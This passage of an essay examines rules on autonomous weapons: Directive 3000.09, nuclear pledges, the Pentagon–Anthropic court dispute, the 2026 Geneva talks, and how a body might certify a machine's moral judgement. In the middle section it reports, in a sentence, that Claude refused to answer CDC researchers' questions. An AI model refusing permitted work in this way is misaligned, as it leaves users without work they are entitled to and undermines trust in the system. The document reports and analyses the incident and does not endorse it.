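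In these cases, no institution is willing to name the people who made the decisions. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon would still decide when the report is complete.

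## What states and developers have agreed

Governments and AI developers have begun to limit what software may decide in war. Most of these rules require a person to exercise judgement at some point before a weapon strikes. Because the rules rely on human judgement, they offer little help with testing a machine's judgement.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

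The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every situation. A person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A commander who sends an underwater drone to hunt submarines for six hours in an empty stretch of sea has arguably exercised enough judgment. But the directive sets no minimum, so it is unclear whether a commander who releases a drone over a town has too.

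The rules on testing are more concrete. The armed forces have to check a weapon's hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for instructions. The forces have to test the weapon again if machine learning later changes how it behaves. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them.

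A test team can use these rules to check whether a drone leaves its assigned area or attacks a decoy. Checking whether it would spare a child like Scharre's girl with the radio would also require a rule defining the right decision, which the directive lacks.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and the review does not cover supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot batteries were doing much the same job in 2003 when they shot down two friendly aircraft. The directive is a policy rather than a statute, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

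### The nuclear pledges

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A warning centre informs such decisions, so the 2022 promise seems to require a person in a post like Petrov's, but the 2024 statement would allow software to replace that person as long as a leader still gave the order to launch.

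Both statements rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but neither prevents AI from advising the people who decide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed forces. The strategy relies on AI to interpret incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A president could therefore keep the pledge and still have only a few minutes to accept or reject an assessment produced largely by software.

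Other states also have no good way to check whether a government keeps such a pledge. They can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see whether an officer questions the information on his screen.

### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over who may set limits on military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on those two uses.

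Anthropic's main reason for the limit on weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that without proper oversight autonomous weapons "cannot be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, as Fortune (2026) reports. He did not reject such weapons on principle, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him as saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense". Unlike Sparrow or the defenders of dignity, he would presumably accept a machine that became good enough. But reliability was not Anthropic's only reason, because it also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

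A company that calls its own product inadequate goes against its commercial interest, which makes the claim more believable. But Amodei's public statement included no error rate for Claude and no comparison with soldiers, so nobody outside the company could judge how far short Claude fell or what improvement would be enough.

The limit also did not rule out using Claude to suggest targets for people to approve, as in the Iran campaign. It existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly observe how the Pentagon used the model.

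### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting in February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the barred purposes. If so, the dispute was mostly about who had the authority to forbid them.

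The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander with missiles approaching cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, also objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). However, the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, and the Pentagon was always free to buy from another supplier.

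On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon issued two formal designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law behind one of them defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or secretly alter a system.

### What the courts decided

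Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August a California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The majority held that this law does not require hostile intent, so it was enough that Claude might fail in an operation. The judges cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. According to Judge Lin's order, that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and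 Anthropic then worked to fix the problem.

Anthropic and the government both worried that Claude was unpredictable. Anthropic feared that it would kill someone it should have spared, and the government feared that it would refuse an order in battle. Leveringhaus values human soldiers partly because they are free to refuse, but the Pentagon treated a similar capacity in software as a defect. However, a model's refusal to answer a question about disease is poor evidence of how it would behave in combat, and refusing an order for bad reasons would not make it more ethical.

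On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from adding safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

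Other developers have moved towards the Pentagon's position. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly includes a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo. He is not neutral, since OpenAI is a competitor, but some employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief on Anthropic's side. Because an army can buy a similar model elsewhere, one company's terms cannot set a standard for it.

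### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A treaty could set a common standard for the armies of every state that joined it. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single member can block a new protocol.

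Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

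The members agreed that a group of government experts should spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, according to Anews.

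Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had reached consensus before the conference on the elements of an instrument, though not on its legal status. An earlier draft of their text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like "appropriate levels" in the American directive, "context-appropriate" leaves the amount of control open. This makes consensus easier but weakens the resulting rule, because a state whose officers approve every strike and a state whose officers only choose an area and a time could both sign the text.

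Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention. The Red Cross points out that in October, in a UN General Assembly committee where no state has a veto, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention. The United States and Russia joined neither, and they would probably stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons too.

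### Existing law or a ban

The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is enough because it already covers attacks with any weapon. In another paper from 2018, the US government added that automation could protect civilians, for example by making strikes more accurate and letting munitions disable themselves. On this view, a ban could forbid weapons that would have spared civilians. This is Arkin's argument applied to treaties, and it too assumes that such weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, for which evidence is missing.

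The Red Cross accepts that existing law applies to autonomous weapons but thinks it leaves too much open. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The UN human rights office fears that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people will spread to armed groups and criminals. Criminals would not join a treaty, but a ban would mean fewer factories making such weapons for them to buy or steal.

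The main practical weakness of a ban is that a drone which needs a pilot can look exactly like one that doesn't. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with nuclear arms control, in which inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Software gives off nothing comparable, and an army could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one with an update after the inspectors had left.

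A state that wants to allow weapons that choose to attack people needs to prove that a machine can choose well. Advocates of a ban have a large advantage because their position doesn't require that proof.

### What a certifying body would need

No state has publicly set up a body to certify that a machine is morally competent to make these decisions. Some of the parts exist already:

| What the body would need | What exists | What is missing |
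|---|---|---|
| A standard | The laws of war and rules of engagement | Agreed answers on "excessive" harm and on lawful attacks that would be wrong |
| Limits on use | Limits on time and area, as in Directive 3000.09 | A reliable way for the weapon to detect that conditions have changed |
| Test cases | Military exercises and written scenarios | Varied cases that the developer has not seen, with real sensor data |
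| A human comparison | Experiments on narrow tasks | Results from trained officers on the same cases |
| Control over changes | Retesting of new versions | Proof that weapons in the field still run the approved version |
| Power to refuse | Senior review inside the Pentagon | Independence from the armed forces that want the weapon |

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before operational use. They give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, and a model does not change once it is in use. Comparing answers is a sound way to test whether a model summarises intelligence reports accurately, but to test moral judgement in the same way, the examiners would need to agree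 on the right answers.

Suppose the body wants to be fairly sure that a weapon wrongly attacks someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions. A weapon with exactly that error rate would pass n independent test cases without a mistake with probability

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

This falls to 5% at about 30,000 cases. If three officers each spent ten minutes deciding the right answer to every case, they would need 15,000 hours, or about four weeks of work for 100 officers, which an air force could easily spare.

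But the officers would not always agree. If they split two to one on 5% of the 30,000 cases, the right answer would be disputed in 1,500, while the body is trying to detect an error rate that would produce about three mistakes. The body could certify the weapon based on its answers in clear cases, such as whether to strike a refugee camp, and require it to hold fire or ask a person in disputed ones. That would work where waiting is safe and the weapon can recognise that a case is disputed. The 30,000 cases would also have to resemble the next war, which no calculation can establish.

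Armies need far fewer tests to approve human officers because they know a great deal about people in general. A cadet who explains in an exam why soldiers must not shoot prisoners may still shoot one in anger, but he won't change his mind because somebody asks the question in another language. Claude changed its decisions when Touchent varied the language, so an examiner can't assume that a model's good answer carries over to the next case as a person's usually would.

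Examiners could rely less on test cases if they could inspect how a model reaches its decisions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to break neural networks into parts people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Independent testing would be hard to achieve even with better methods. The Pentagon approves the weapons it wants, whereas airlines do not certify their own aircraft. An outside body would need access to secret targeting rules and test cases, and an enemy who obtained them could learn how to make a weapon hold fire or attack the wrong people. A state might therefore have to choose between letting the public check its tests and keeping them secret from enemies.

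A certificate would also affect who is held responsible for a mistake. A commander who used an approved weapon within its limits could blame the certifying body, and the body could reply that the weapon had passed every test. Before approving any weapon, the state would have to decide who investigates a wrongful death, who explains it to the family and who compensates them.
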